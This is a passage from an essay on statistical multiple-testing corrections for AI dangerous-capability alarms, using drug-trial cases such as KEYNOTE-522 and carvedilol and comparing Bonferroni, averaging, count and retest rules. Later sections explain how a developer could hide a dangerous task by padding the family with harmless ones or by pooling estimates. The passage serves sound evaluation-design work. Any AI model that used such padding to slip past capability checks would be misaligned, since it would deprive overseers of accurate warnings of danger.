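After step 1, the company could have rejected H3 before H2, because 0.015 is also below 0.02. H4 would then have had 0.02, and rejecting H2 later would have raised that to the same 0.05. The order in which the company rejects hypotheses in a graph never changes the final result.

Neither Holm's nor Hochberg's method would have rejected anything here. For four endpoints, both compare the smallest p-value, 0.015, with 0.0125, and the larger p-values miss their thresholds as well. The graph does better because it concentrates alpha on H1, whose p-value turned out to be small enough to reject it. If the p-value for H1 had been 0.06, the company could have claimed nothing, because H2's p-value of 0.02 is above its alpha of 0.01 and H3 would have had no alpha.

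A graph can also permit claims that its designers didn't intend. In a common use of this layout, H1 and H3 are the primary and secondary null hypotheses for a low dose of a drug, and H2 and H4 are those for a high dose. *Sequentially rejective graphical multiple comparison procedures based on Bonferroni tests*, a guide to the R package graphicalMCP, uses this example. Suppose the high dose succeeds on both endpoints and the low dose fails on its primary one. With the arrows above, H4 then sends its alpha to H3, so the company could claim a secondary benefit for a dose with no proven primary benefit. The error rate is still under control, but few regulators would want that claim. Redirecting the arrows so that H3 sends its alpha to H2 and H4 sends its alpha to H1 prevents this. In the worked example, this change leaves all four results the same.

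### A graph from a cancer trial

KEYNOTE-522 tested the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab, added to chemotherapy, in 1,174 patients with early triple-negative breast cancer. Peter Schmid and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2020 and 2024, and the published protocol includes the testing graph. The total one-sided alpha was 0.025:

| Endpoint | Level | Starting alpha | Pembrolizumab | Placebo |
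|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invasive cancer left at surgery | Primary | 0.005 | 64.8% | 51.2% |
| Alive at three years without progression, recurrence or a second cancer | Primary | 0.02 | 84.5% | 76.8% |
| Alive at five years | Secondary | 0 | 86.6% | 81.7% |

The split reflects how long each endpoint takes to measure. Surgeons can see within months whether any cancer is left, while recurrences take years to appear. The researchers tested the early endpoint with a fifth of their alpha. When it succeeded, that fifth passed to event-free survival, which they could then test with the full 0.025. That test also succeeded, so the full 0.025 passed to overall survival, which had started with none, and the third test succeeded too. The researchers analysed the survival data several times during the trial, and each analysis could use only part of the alpha on its node.

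### Carvedilol and the deaths nobody had planned to test

In the early 1990s, four US trials compared carvedilol, a beta-blocker, with placebo in patients with heart failure. *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (1996) reported on all 1,094 patients together. Three of the trials aimed to improve exercise tolerance, and none of the three found a significant improvement, according to *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* in the doctors' newsletter Sensible Medicine. But across all four trials, 31 patients on placebo had died (7.8%), compared with 22 on carvedilol (3.2%). The reported reduction in the risk of death was 65% (confidence interval 39% to 80%, p < 0.001). The monitoring board stopped the programme early because of this reduction, according to *New advances in beta-blocker therapy in heart failure*.

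Total mortality was neither a primary nor a secondary endpoint, so it would have had no alpha under any of the plans described above, whatever its p-value.

The biostatisticians Lloyd Fisher and Lemuel Moyé disagreed about what should follow. They set out the background together in *Carvedilol and the Food and Drug Administration approval process* (1999), and each then argued his side in a separate paper.

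Moyé argued for discipline, and in Sensible Medicine's account he compares alpha to a glassful of chances for a false positive. The trials had used up their alpha on exercise tolerance, so none remained for mortality. A trial is designed around the endpoint its researchers declare in advance, and if they can replace it with a better-looking one afterwards, the public may end up taking drugs that don't work.

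Fisher argued for judgement, saying that the evidence on survival could justify approval even though the trials had not met the FDA's usual standard. The investigators took the same view and asked the FDA to look past exercise tolerance, arguing that death matters more, the reduction in deaths was large and chance was an unlikely explanation.

The p-value gives this side some support. A result below 0.001 would survive Bonferroni's correction for 50 endpoints, and there are probably fewer than 50 outcomes that would have impressed a regulator as much as death. But the correction requires a list of the endpoints being tested, and there was none. The researchers had also pooled four trials and stopped early because of this result, which tends to make an effect look larger than it is. Moyé's argument has a limit too. It shows that the testing plan no longer limits the error once the allowed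 error has been used up, but not that the fall in deaths was very probably a false positive, as Sensible Medicine concludes from it. That probability depends on how often unexpected findings of this kind hold up.

Sensible Medicine cites two other heart failure drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, whose first trials found large reductions in deaths although mortality was not the primary endpoint. Later, larger trials confirmed neither reduction, and the one for vesnarinone found more deaths on the drug than on placebo. But these larger trials were published only after the FDA had decided on carvedilol.

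The FDA's advisory panel first considered carvedilol for heart failure in May 1996 and voted 4–2 against it. The Pharma Letter's *SB Fails To Get CHF Backing For Carvedilol* (1996) reported that one US trial had shown that the drug slowed the progression of heart failure, but that the panel found no confirmatory evidence. When the manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, returned in February 1997, the panel voted 8–2 in favour, according to BioCentury's *Cardiovascular panel relents* (1997).

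Both the evidence and the panel had changed between the two hearings. A trial of 415 patients in Australia and New Zealand had again found no improvement in exercise time, but the combined risk of death or hospital admission for heart failure was 26% lower on carvedilol. *More News on Carvedilol* presumes that this trial and a reanalysis of the US data influenced the panel. Relias Media's *Carvedilol, what is it?* says that FDA officials concluded from the material at the second hearing that carvedilol reduced deaths and hospital stays by 35%. Sensible Medicine describes the first panel as full of statisticians and the second as weighted towards clinicians, so we can't tell from the two votes how much of the shift was due to the new evidence.

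According to The Pharma Letter's *FDA clears SB's carvedilol for CHF*, the FDA then approved the drug for slowing the progression of disease, as shown by cardiovascular death, cardiovascular hospital stays or the need to adjust other heart failure drugs. This wording is close to the endpoint on which a US trial had succeeded, and it mentions death only as one sign of progression. The FDA had in effect waited for a second trial and then approved a narrower claim than the investigators wanted.

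Carvedilol does save lives. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Copernicus Trial Shows Major Mortality Reduction With Carvedilol In Advanced Heart Failure* reported that the COPERNICUS trial, in 2,289 patients with severe heart failure, stopped in March 2000 because the benefit was so clear. The risk of death was 35% lower on the drug. These patients were sicker than most of those in the US trials, so the comparison with the earlier 65% is loose, but we would expect a smaller effect because the earlier result attracted attention for being so large.

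A fallback plan could have settled the matter in advance. The FDA's later example, which allots 0.04 to exercise capacity and 0.01 to mortality, fits the US programme almost exactly, and the mortality p-value of below 0.001 would have met the 0.01 threshold. The plan would have had to cover all four trials together, because no single trial had many deaths. Someone would also have had to think of mortality beforehand, when experts evidently didn't expect the drug to reduce it.

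Reserving alpha for deaths doesn't help if the reserve is too small. The CAPRICORN trial tested carvedilol after heart attacks, and its single primary endpoint was originally death from any cause. During the trial, the organisers became concerned that there would be too few deaths, so they switched to two primary endpoints. They assigned an alpha of 0.045 to the composite of death or cardiovascular hospital stay and only 0.005 to death alone. The composite had a p-value of 0.30, so it would have failed even with the full 0.05. Deaths were 23% lower on carvedilol, with a p-value of 0.03, which missed the new threshold but would have met the original one.

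## Objections to correction, and the alternatives

In the CAPRICORN trial, the fall in deaths missed its threshold only because the organisers had moved most of the alpha to another endpoint. It seems odd that the same data would have counted as a success under the original plan, and some epidemiologists object to correction for this reason.

### Missed effects and unrelated tests

The clearest objection, according to *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020), came from Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman pointed out that correction reduces false positives only by making researchers miss more real associations. Routine correction also starts by assuming that chance explains whatever researchers observe. Rothman thought this undermined empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws.

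Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on what else was tested. A doctor who applied such a correction might call a patient's red cell count abnormally low, but call the same count normal after also ordering a platelet count.

Correction does reduce power. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, Bonferroni's method cut the chance of flagging a task from 83% to 23% when the task's true success rate was 65%. An evaluator can recover the power by using more items, but they cost money.

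The second objection rests on a confusion between evidence and decisions. The p-value for one task stays the same however many other tasks the evaluator runs. But if any flag can block a release, each added task is another chance to block it wrongly. Perneger accepts this for decisions and gives the example of a factory that ships light bulbs in lots of 1,000 and rejects a lot if too many bulbs in a sample are defective. If the factory took 20 samples from each lot and rejected the lot when any one failed, it would throw away too many good lots, and Bonferroni's method would fix this. The same reasoning applies to a release decision that any of 200 tasks can block.

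Perneger also accepts correction when a healthy person has many laboratory tests at a check-up, but not when a patient may be having a heart attack and one blood test points to it. Most AI evaluation tasks resemble the check-up. When evaluators run a task because they already suspect a particular ability, it is more like the heart attack case, and a more lenient threshold makes sense.

Perneger's hardest question is which tests a correction should cover. It could include unpublished tests, later papers on the same data, or every test in a researcher's career. Niehaus and colleagues made a similar point in their comment to the FDA. The agency will almost certainly make at least one type I error across all its decisions, but it would hardly ever approve a drug if it corrected for all those decisions together. If a family contains only the tests that can change one decision, as proposed earlier,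 it has a natural limit.

### One hypothesis or the whole family

Rubin argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) that many researchers correct for a claim they never make. Suppose a researcher tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, each at an alpha of 0.05. The claim "they differ on at least one subject" needs a correction because a false positive on any of the three tests could lead to it. Its error rate is about 14% if the tests are independent and there are no differences. The claim "they differ on biology" depends on one test, so its error rate is 5% however many other subjects the researcher tests. Rubin says this would hold even for millions of tests, and *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests the researcher doesn't report.

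Goeman (2022), reviewing an earlier paper by Rubin, replied that the family-wise error rate also applies when some null hypotheses are false. The example is a study of whether any of 20 colours of jelly bean causes acne. If none does, uncorrected tests at 0.05 produce at least one false claim 64% of the time. If two colours do, the figure is still 60%.

Strong control covers both cases, so a researcher who corrects can also say which colours gave a significant result. Frane makes this point against Perneger, who had compared a corrected result to telling a patient that some of 20 laboratory tests were abnormal without saying which. That comparison fits a single overall test, but not Bonferroni's method, which identifies the individual significant results.

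Goeman also finds a logical flaw in Rubin's rule. The rule allows a researcher to claim without correction that teal jelly beans cause acne, but requires correction for the claim that at least one colour does, even though the second claim follows from the first.

The two sides have different readers in mind. The risk of a false positive is 5% for a reader who wanted to know about teal before the study, but 64% for one who hears only about whichever colour turned out significant, because the results determined which claim to make. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing teal in advance and ignoring the other colours.

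The papers disagree less about release decisions than their titles suggest. Rubin's rule requires a correction if any single flag can block the release. Rubin argues against correction when each flag has only a small consequence of its own, such as a closer look at that task.

### What a threshold implies about costs

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, call it unwise never to correct, especially in large searches, where nobody can judge by intuition how many results are due to chance. But they think Bonferroni's method is justified only if real effects are very rare and false positives are so much more harmful than misses that a power of a few percent is acceptable. Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, adds that the right correction is extremely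 sensitive to how harmful each kind of error is, so people whom the errors harm differently will inevitably disagree about it.

If the costs are known, they determine the threshold. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given the test results. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Raising the alarm is therefore cheaper when:

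p × M > (1 − p) × F

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives:

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of danger. An evaluator should act when these odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%.

The evaluator finds the odds that a model is dangerous by multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the score is for a dangerous model as for a safe one. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds on 65% of the items in a 100-item task and a safe one on 50%. A score of 61 is then 8.1 times as probable for the dangerous model. If the chance of danger was 10% before the test, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 0.9:1.

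The same calculation can start from a threshold and find the costs that would justify it. The table gives these costs for the uncorrected threshold of 61 and for Bonferroni's threshold of 69 for 200 tasks. The share of false flags comes from a formula in *The quest for an optimal alpha* that combines alpha, power and the share of null hypotheses that are false.

| Score needed for a flag | Chance of danger on the task before the test | Share of flags that are false | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm, that justifies the threshold |
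|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 10% | 16% | 1.1 to 2.1 times |
| 69 | 10% | 0.4% | 1/128 to 1/69 |
| 61 | 0.05% | 98% | 246 to 457 times |
| 69 | 0.05% | 44% | 1.7 to 3.2 times |

The second row supports Greenland's complaint. If each task has a 10% chance of revealing a danger, Bonferroni's threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is about 100 times as bad as a miss, which is absurd for a dangerous AI system. But the chance per task may be much lower. It is 0.05% if there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous on exactly one of the 200 tasks, and each task is equally likely to be that one. Bonferroni's threshold then implies about the same relative harm of false alarms and misses as the uncorrected threshold does for a single task with a 10% chance of danger. The correction is therefore reasonable when adding tasks divides the same overall chance of danger among more of them, and too strict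 when each task adds a new danger.

The third row is an argument against correction even when danger is rare. If a miss does 300 times as much harm as a false alarm, an evaluator should accept that 98% of flags are false. If the chance of danger is 10% and a miss does 100 times as much harm, the evaluator should hold the model back before any test and release it only if it scores 53 or less. A large enough difference in harm therefore shifts the burden of proof, as a rule-out claim does.

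The method's weakness is that nobody knows these harms and probabilities well. False alarms mostly harm the developer, while misses mostly harm the public, so the developer and the public may never agree on a ratio between these harms. A fixed alpha has the same problem, since it implies a ratio that nobody has stated.

The response can also vary with the strength of the evidence. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* ties stronger actions to stricter thresholds. In its example, researchers studying dogs' diets enlist local vets if a result is significant at 0.05, and start a wider campaign if it is significant at 0.01.

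### Pulling noisy estimates towards their group

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) make two arguments in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. The first is that a true effect is almost never exactly zero, so researchers should worry about claiming an effect in the wrong direction or greatly misjudging its size, rather than about type I errors. This is persuasive for a study of teaching methods but changes little for an alarm. An alarm's null hypothesis is that the model is at or below the danger line, so a false flag already places the model on the wrong side of that line.

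Their second argument is that the estimates themselves need correcting. Classical methods leave each estimate where it is and widen the interval around it. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, treats the true values in a group as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the group's mean. This is partial pooling:

new estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group mean

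w = V / (V + S²)

V is the variance of the true values across the group, and S is the standard error of the task's own score. A score gets a small weight if it is noisy or if the true values in its group hardly differ.

Suppose a group of cyber tasks has a mean success rate of 30%, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 items per task, the standard error is also about 5 points, so w = 25/(25 + 25) = ½. A task with a score of 40 gets an estimate of 35, and one with a score of 26 gets 28. The gap between them falls by half, from 14 points to 7, but its uncertainty falls by only about 30%, so fewer differences are significant at the same alpha.

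Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with coaching for the SAT, a US university entrance test, at eight schools. The raw estimates of the gain from coaching ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. Partial pooling moved the 28 to 11 and the −3 to 6. They also simulated 1,000 similar studies in which the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair of schools. Uncorrected tests gave at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and 37% of the significant differences were in the wrong direction. The hierarchical model gave at least one in 5% of the studies, and 11% of its significant differences were in the wrong direction.

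The model pools less when the groups really differ, an adjustment that a fixed correction can't make. In a comparison of mathematics scores across US states, the model supported more confident claims than a correction for the false discovery rate.

But partial pooling can hide the one task that matters. Suppose one of the cyber tasks has a score of 61, and the danger line is 50. A separate test flags the task, with a p-value of about 0.02. Partial pooling lowers the estimate to 45.5 and puts the chance that the true rate is above the line at only 10%. This adjustment is right if the high score is luck, but it could also hide a dangerous skill that the other tasks don't require.

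Adding harmless tasks lowers the estimate for a dangerous task even further. Suppose one task has a true rate and a score of 60%, all the others have a true rate of 30%, and the evaluator uses the scores to estimate how much the true rates vary. In a group of 20 tasks, the typical estimate for the dangerous task is about 50%. In a group of 200, it is about 35%, because a single outlier hardly affects the estimated variation. A developer could therefore hide a dangerous result by adding harmless tasks, without changing any score.

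The model assumes that, before seeing the data, nobody has a reason to expect one member of the group to score higher than another. Gelman and colleagues warn that this assumption is harder to defend for outcomes from very different areas, and say they wouldn't treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as one group. An evaluator could pool variants of one task but keep biology tasks separate from cyber tasks.

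The hierarchical model can also include known differences between tasks. Greenland and Hofman, who also favour hierarchical models, describe studies of diet that relate the effects of foods to the nutrients they contain. An evaluator could similarly pull each task's estimate towards the average for tasks that need the same skills. A distribution with heavier tails, which allows for occasional extreme values, pulls outliers less. More items also reduce the pull. With 1,000 items instead of 100, the task with a score of 61% gets an estimate of 58% instead of 45.5%. For an alarm, it is safer to test each task's raw score as well, and use the pooled estimates to describe the AI model's overall abilities.

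### Who gains from a positive result

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, ask why a regulator should require a correction. In their model, a company decides whether to run a trial by comparing the trial's cost with the expected profit. The regulator wants to set alpha low enough that a company with useless treatments has no reason to run a trial in the hope of a false positive.

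Suppose a trial tests J treatments, or one treatment in J groups of patients, and each approval is worth b to the company. If none of them works, the company can expect J × alpha false approvals, worth b × J × alpha. The gamble doesn't pay if this is no more than the cost of the trial, C. The highest alpha that deters it is:

alpha = C / (b × J)

If a trial costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, alpha has to be divided by the number of hypotheses, J, which is Bonferroni's correction. If each additional hypothesis costs as much as the first, the trial's total cost, C, grows in proportion to J and alpha stays the same, so no correction is needed.

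Real trials are in between. Using published data on trial costs, Viviano and colleagues calculated these levels for a regulator who would use 5% for a single test:

| Number of tests | Level under the economic model | Level under Šidák's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Very many | 1.4% | close to 0% |

The figures in the middle column fit a trial in which each extra hypothesis adds 28% of the cost of a single-hypothesis trial. For example, if a trial costs $50 million and an approval is worth $1 billion, alpha is 50/1,000, or 5%. With two hypotheses, the trial would cost $64 million and alpha would be 64/2,000, or 3.2%. In a second data set, from evaluations of anti-poverty programmes, costs rose only slowly with the number of treatments, and the significance levels were close to Šidák's.

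The model explains why correction depends on the setting, but it has odd consequences. A very profitable drug would have to meet a stricter standard than an unprofitable one, and a larger, more expensive trial would get a more lenient threshold. The model also assumes that companies fix their plans in advance, and it covers separate decisions about treatments or patient groups rather than several endpoints that inform one decision.

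In their comment to the FDA, the same three economists suggest a level of about 0.158 for each of two co-primary endpoints, which would raise a useless drug's chance of passing both from 0.000625 to 0.025. The FDA refuses looser levels because every endpoint is essential.

Suppose a drug works on only one of the two endpoints, and its test on that endpoint has 80% power at the 0.025 level. Loosening the level for both endpoints to 0.158 would raise this drug's chance of approval from 2% to 15%. For a drug that works equally well on both endpoints, the chance would rise from 64% to 93%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common drugs of the first kind are and how much harm they do. The FDA's refusal to loosen the levels makes sense if approving one is a serious error.

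In AI evaluation, the economic argument supports a correction close to Bonferroni's for any claim that the developer would like to make, because adding another task costs little once the software for automated tasks is built. But a developer gains nothing from an alarm, so it has no reason to add tasks in the hope that one will raise an alarm by chance. A correction for alarms therefore has to be justified by the harm that false alarms cause.

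### Bayesian designs at the FDA

Bayesian methods combine a prior distribution, which describes what is known about an effect before a study, with the study's data. This produces a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible size of effect. In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on using these methods for a trial's main conclusions, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The guidance was still a draft in June, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

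A trial of this kind typically succeeds if the probability that the effect exceeds some minimum, a, is greater than a required level, c. The draft describes several ways to choose these numbers:

- The company can set them so that the family-wise error rate stays at a chosen level, typically one-sided 0.025. The FDA considers this suitable for complex designs that change during the trial, and for priors that contain little information.
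- If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the company and the FDA can interpret the probability directly. A 98% probability that the drug works leaves a 2% probability that it doesn't, and they decide whether that is low enough.
- They can choose the rule with the lowest expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. The cost-based threshold above is a simple version of this.

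A Bayesian analysis doesn't remove the multiple testing problem by itself. With a flat prior, which favours no effect size over any other, a 97.5% probability of benefit corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.025 in simple cases. A company that analysed ten independent endpoints this way and needed only one success would have a 22% chance of a false claim for a useless drug. Protection against such false claims comes from a sceptical prior, a hierarchical model or a stricter probability threshold.

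The FDA wants companies to specify and justify the prior in advance, and to simulate how the trial would perform if the prior were wrong. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the agency's draft as demanding explicit success criteria and well-supported priors, rather than simply permitting Bayesian methods.

The FDA has already accepted a prior based on earlier data. The main analysis for Rebyota, a treatment approved in 2022 to prevent repeated gut infections, combined a late-stage trial with results from an earlier one. An AI developer could use a previous model's scores as the prior for a new model. But if the new model is much more capable, that prior would pull its estimated scores down towards its predecessor's. The simulations the FDA asks for would show how large a jump in ability the analysis could miss.

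## Whether one signal, several or an aggregate should raise the alarm

An alarm rule turns all the test results into one decision, and the best rule depends on what pattern of results a dangerous system would produce. A model might have one dangerous skill and be harmless otherwise, or it might be slightly above the danger threshold on every task. Rules that are good at detecting one of these patterns tend to miss the other.

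The comparison below uses 200 independent tests, each of the null hypothesis that the model is not above the danger line on that task. As before, the safe system sits exactly on the line in all 200. There are three dangerous systems:

- **Concentrated danger:** one task is 3 standard errors above the line, and the rest are on it.
- **Intermediate danger:** ten tasks are 2 standard errors above the line.
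- **Diffuse danger:** every task is 0.3 standard errors above the line.

If a task has 100 items and the line is set at 50% correct, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The true success rates on the dangerous tasks are then about 65%, 60% and 51.5%.

### Four alarm rules

The simplest rule raises the alarm if any task has a p-value below 0.05, which requires a score more than 1.64 standard errors above the line. The task with concentrated danger scores that high 91% of the time, but almost every safe system also has at least one task that does.

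Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which takes a score 3.48 standard errors above the line. The dangerous task's score varies around 3, so it reaches 3.48 only 32% of the time. (The earlier figure of 23% for a true success rate of 65% was lower because alpha was 0.025.)

The average rule expresses each score as a distance from the line in standard errors, adds up the 200 distances and divides by √200 (about 14.1). For a safe system the result varies around 0 with a standard error of 1, so the alarm threshold is 1.64. One task that is 3 standard errors from the line moves the result by 0.21 (3/√200), while 200 tasks that are each 0.3 standard errors from it move the result by 4.24 (60/√200).

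The count rule raises the alarm if at least 16 tasks have p-values below 0.05. A safe system has ten such tasks on average, and it reaches 16 or more only 4.4% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 15 would increase the false alarm rate to 7.8%.

| Rule | False alarms | Concentrated danger caught | Intermediate danger caught | Diffuse danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag at 0.05 | over 99.9% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
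| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 32% | 51% | 14% |
| Average of all tasks | 5.0% | 8% | 41% | 99.5% |
| At least 16 flags at 0.05 | 4.4% | 7% | 53% | 71% |

For the two rules that act on single flags, the table counts only flags on dangerous tasks. Including false flags that arise by chance on other tasks would raise Bonferroni's figure from 32% to 35%.

The first rule raises the alarm for practically every system, so its high detection rates don't help identify the dangerous ones. None of the other three rules does well on both concentrated and diffuse danger. An evaluator can split alpha, giving 0.025 to Bonferroni's method and 0.025 to the average. This combination detects concentrated danger through the dangerous task itself 25% of the time, and diffuse danger 99% of the time.

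The average, like a benchmark index, can also hide one dangerous result among many harmless ones. If the 199 harmless tasks are 1 standard error below the line instead of on it, the average almost never raises the alarm, while Bonferroni's method still catches the dangerous task 32% of the time. An alarm from the average or the count doesn't identify the dangerous tasks, so the developer has to investigate further before choosing safeguards.

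### Which pattern to expect

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, worked out which test is best when only some of a very large number of effects are real. They compared a test based on the single largest result, which is equivalent to Bonferroni's method, with one that adds up the squares of all the results. The sum of squares is close to the best possible test when the number of real effects is above the square root of the number of tests. The largest result is best when that number is below the fourth root. For 200 tasks, these limits are about 14 and 4, but they are only a rough guide because the proofs concern much larger numbers of tests. A sum of squares would also be a poor alarm because it grows even when a model is far below the line.

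Between the two limits, they recommend a method called higher criticism. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace it to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests, finds 11 significant at the 5% level and is delighted, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a score for the whole set of N tests:

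√N × (share significant at alpha − alpha) / √(alpha × (1 − alpha))

The young scientist's score is −0.43, and Tukey suggested treating 2 or more as significant. Sixteen flags out of 200 give 1.95, so his threshold is nearly the same as the count rule above. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every alpha up to a limit such as 0.5, instead of only at 0.05, and take the highest. Their method can detect a few moderately strong effects as well as many weak ones. Because it uses the highest of many scores, it needs a higher threshold, which was 4.77 in their simulations with 1,000 tests and an error rate of 5%.

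The result can depend heavily on what the evaluator assumes about scores when there is no effect. In a leukaemia data set with 3,571 genes, Donoho and Jin got a p-value of about 0.00005 by assuming a normal distribution and about 0.01 by shuffling the data.

Evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggests that AI abilities mostly rise together. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. Part of this pattern comes from newer models being better at everything. Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%.

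An evaluator can't safely assume that danger will be spread across many tests, because the remaining variance leaves room for it to be concentrated in a few. If one dimension explains 79.4% of the variance, a model's score on a typical benchmark differs from what its general ability predicts by about 0.45 of the standard deviation across models. Specialised training could widen these differences. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the main dimension's share fell from 92% among eight models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and neither analysis covers tests of dangerous skills.

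### Retesting flagged tasks on fresh items

Retesting lets an evaluator use a lenient threshold without raising the alarm constantly. Suppose the evaluator flags every task with a p-value below 0.05, retests those tasks on new items, and raises the alarm only if a retest has a p-value below 0.005. A task on the danger line meets both thresholds with probability 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.00025. This is Bonferroni's threshold for 200 tasks, so the false alarm rate is again 4.9%.

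The task with concentrated danger passes the first step 91% of the time and the second 66% of the time, so the rule detects it 61% of the time, up from 32%. When danger is intermediate, the rule detects at least one dangerous task 86% of the time, up from 51%. It still detects diffuse danger only 18% of the time.

For a safe system, the evaluator has to retest about ten tasks, which adds 5% to the total number of items. Spreading those extra items evenly over all 200 tasks would raise Bonferroni's detection rate from 32% to just 34%. Retesting does better because it adds items only to the tasks where the danger might be.

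An evaluator can also choose different thresholds or a larger retest. All four designs below have a false alarm rate of about 5%:

| First threshold | Retest threshold | Items in the retest | Tasks retested for a safe system | Concentrated danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | Same number | 10 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | Twice as many | 10 | 87% |
| 0.0158 | 0.0158 | Same number | 3 | 64% |
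| 0.0158 | 0.0158 | Twice as many | 3 | 79% |

A lenient first threshold is better when retests can be large, because later steps can't catch a dangerous task that the first step missed.

The multiplication is valid only if the retest uses fresh items. If the evaluator reuses the same items, any luck in their selection carries over, and the retest is likely to confirm a false flag. The evaluator also has to fix the number of retests in advance. If a developer could demand a second retest after a confirmation, and release the model if either retest came out below the threshold, the detection rate in the first design would fall from 61% to 40%.

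### Errors that affect many tasks at once

The correlations that Zhu found concern models' abilities, and they affect whether danger is likely to be diffuse. How often a safe system causes a false alarm depends instead on how correlated the *errors* in its scores are. These errors are correlated if, for example, the same biased grader scores every task.

The next table shows what happens if the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.1. On 100-item tasks, this corresponds to a typical shared error of 1.6 percentage points.

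| Rule | False alarms with independent errors | False alarms with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag at 0.05 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Average of all tasks | 5.0% | 36% |
| At least 16 flags at 0.05 | 4.4% | 19% |
| Flag at 0.05, confirm at 0.005 | 4.9% | 7% |

Correlation makes false flags cluster, so fewer safe systems have at least one. With a correlation of 0.5, the false alarm rate is 65% for the any-flag rule and 2.3% for Bonferroni's method. Mandujano Reyes saw the same effect in comparisons between models. Clustering is a serious problem for the average and the count, which rely on errors cancelling out. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the average's false alarm rate to 17%.

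The evaluator can raise the thresholds until false alarms are back at 5%, but these rules then lose most of their benefit. With a correlation of 0.1, the average catches 24% of diffuse danger instead of 99.5%, and the count catches about 20% instead of 71%. Bonferroni's method drops only from 14% to 12% for diffuse danger and stays at 32% for concentrated danger. The average's chance of catching concentrated danger falls from 8% to between 5% and 6%.

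A grader that is slightly too generous on every task produces the same scores as a model that is slightly too capable on every task, so no statistical analysis of the scores can tell them apart. Adding items shrinks the sampling errors but not the grading error that all the items share. The evaluator has to measure that shared error directly, for example by having people grade a random sample of answers.

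The 7% false alarm rate for the retest assumes that the same shared error affects both rounds. If the evaluator uses a different grader for the retest, and the two graders' errors are independent, the rate stays below 5%. The chance of catching concentrated danger is about 61% in both cases.

### How harmless tasks can hide a dangerous one

Adding harmless tasks to a family makes Bonferroni's threshold stricter for the rest. The chance of catching one task that is 3 standard errors above the line therefore falls as the family grows:

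| Tasks in the family | Threshold for each task | Dangerous task caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 66% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 46% |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 19% |

A developer with 50 meaningful tasks could therefore add 150 harmless ones, appear more thorough and reduce the chance of detection from 46% to 32%. If the model is far below the line on the added tasks, they can't produce false alarms, so the true false alarm rate is about 1.2% rather than the permitted 5%, and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

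Padding also reduces the retest rule's detection rate, from 76% with 50 tasks to 61% with 200. The detection rate falls most for the average. With 50 tasks that are each 0.3 standard errors above the line, the average raises the alarm 68% of the time, but it almost never does after the developer adds 150 tasks that are each 1 standard error below the line.

Padding can be unintentional. The widest family that Gupta and colleagues considered included a run at full numerical precision that only repeated an existing test. An evaluator can limit the problem by giving each risk area a fixed share of alpha before anyone lists the tasks. If cyber has a quarter of the total, for instance, adding biology tasks doesn't make a cyber alarm harder to raise. Within an area, each task should correspond to a stated way the model could cause harm.

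### Testing whether at least k tasks are dangerous

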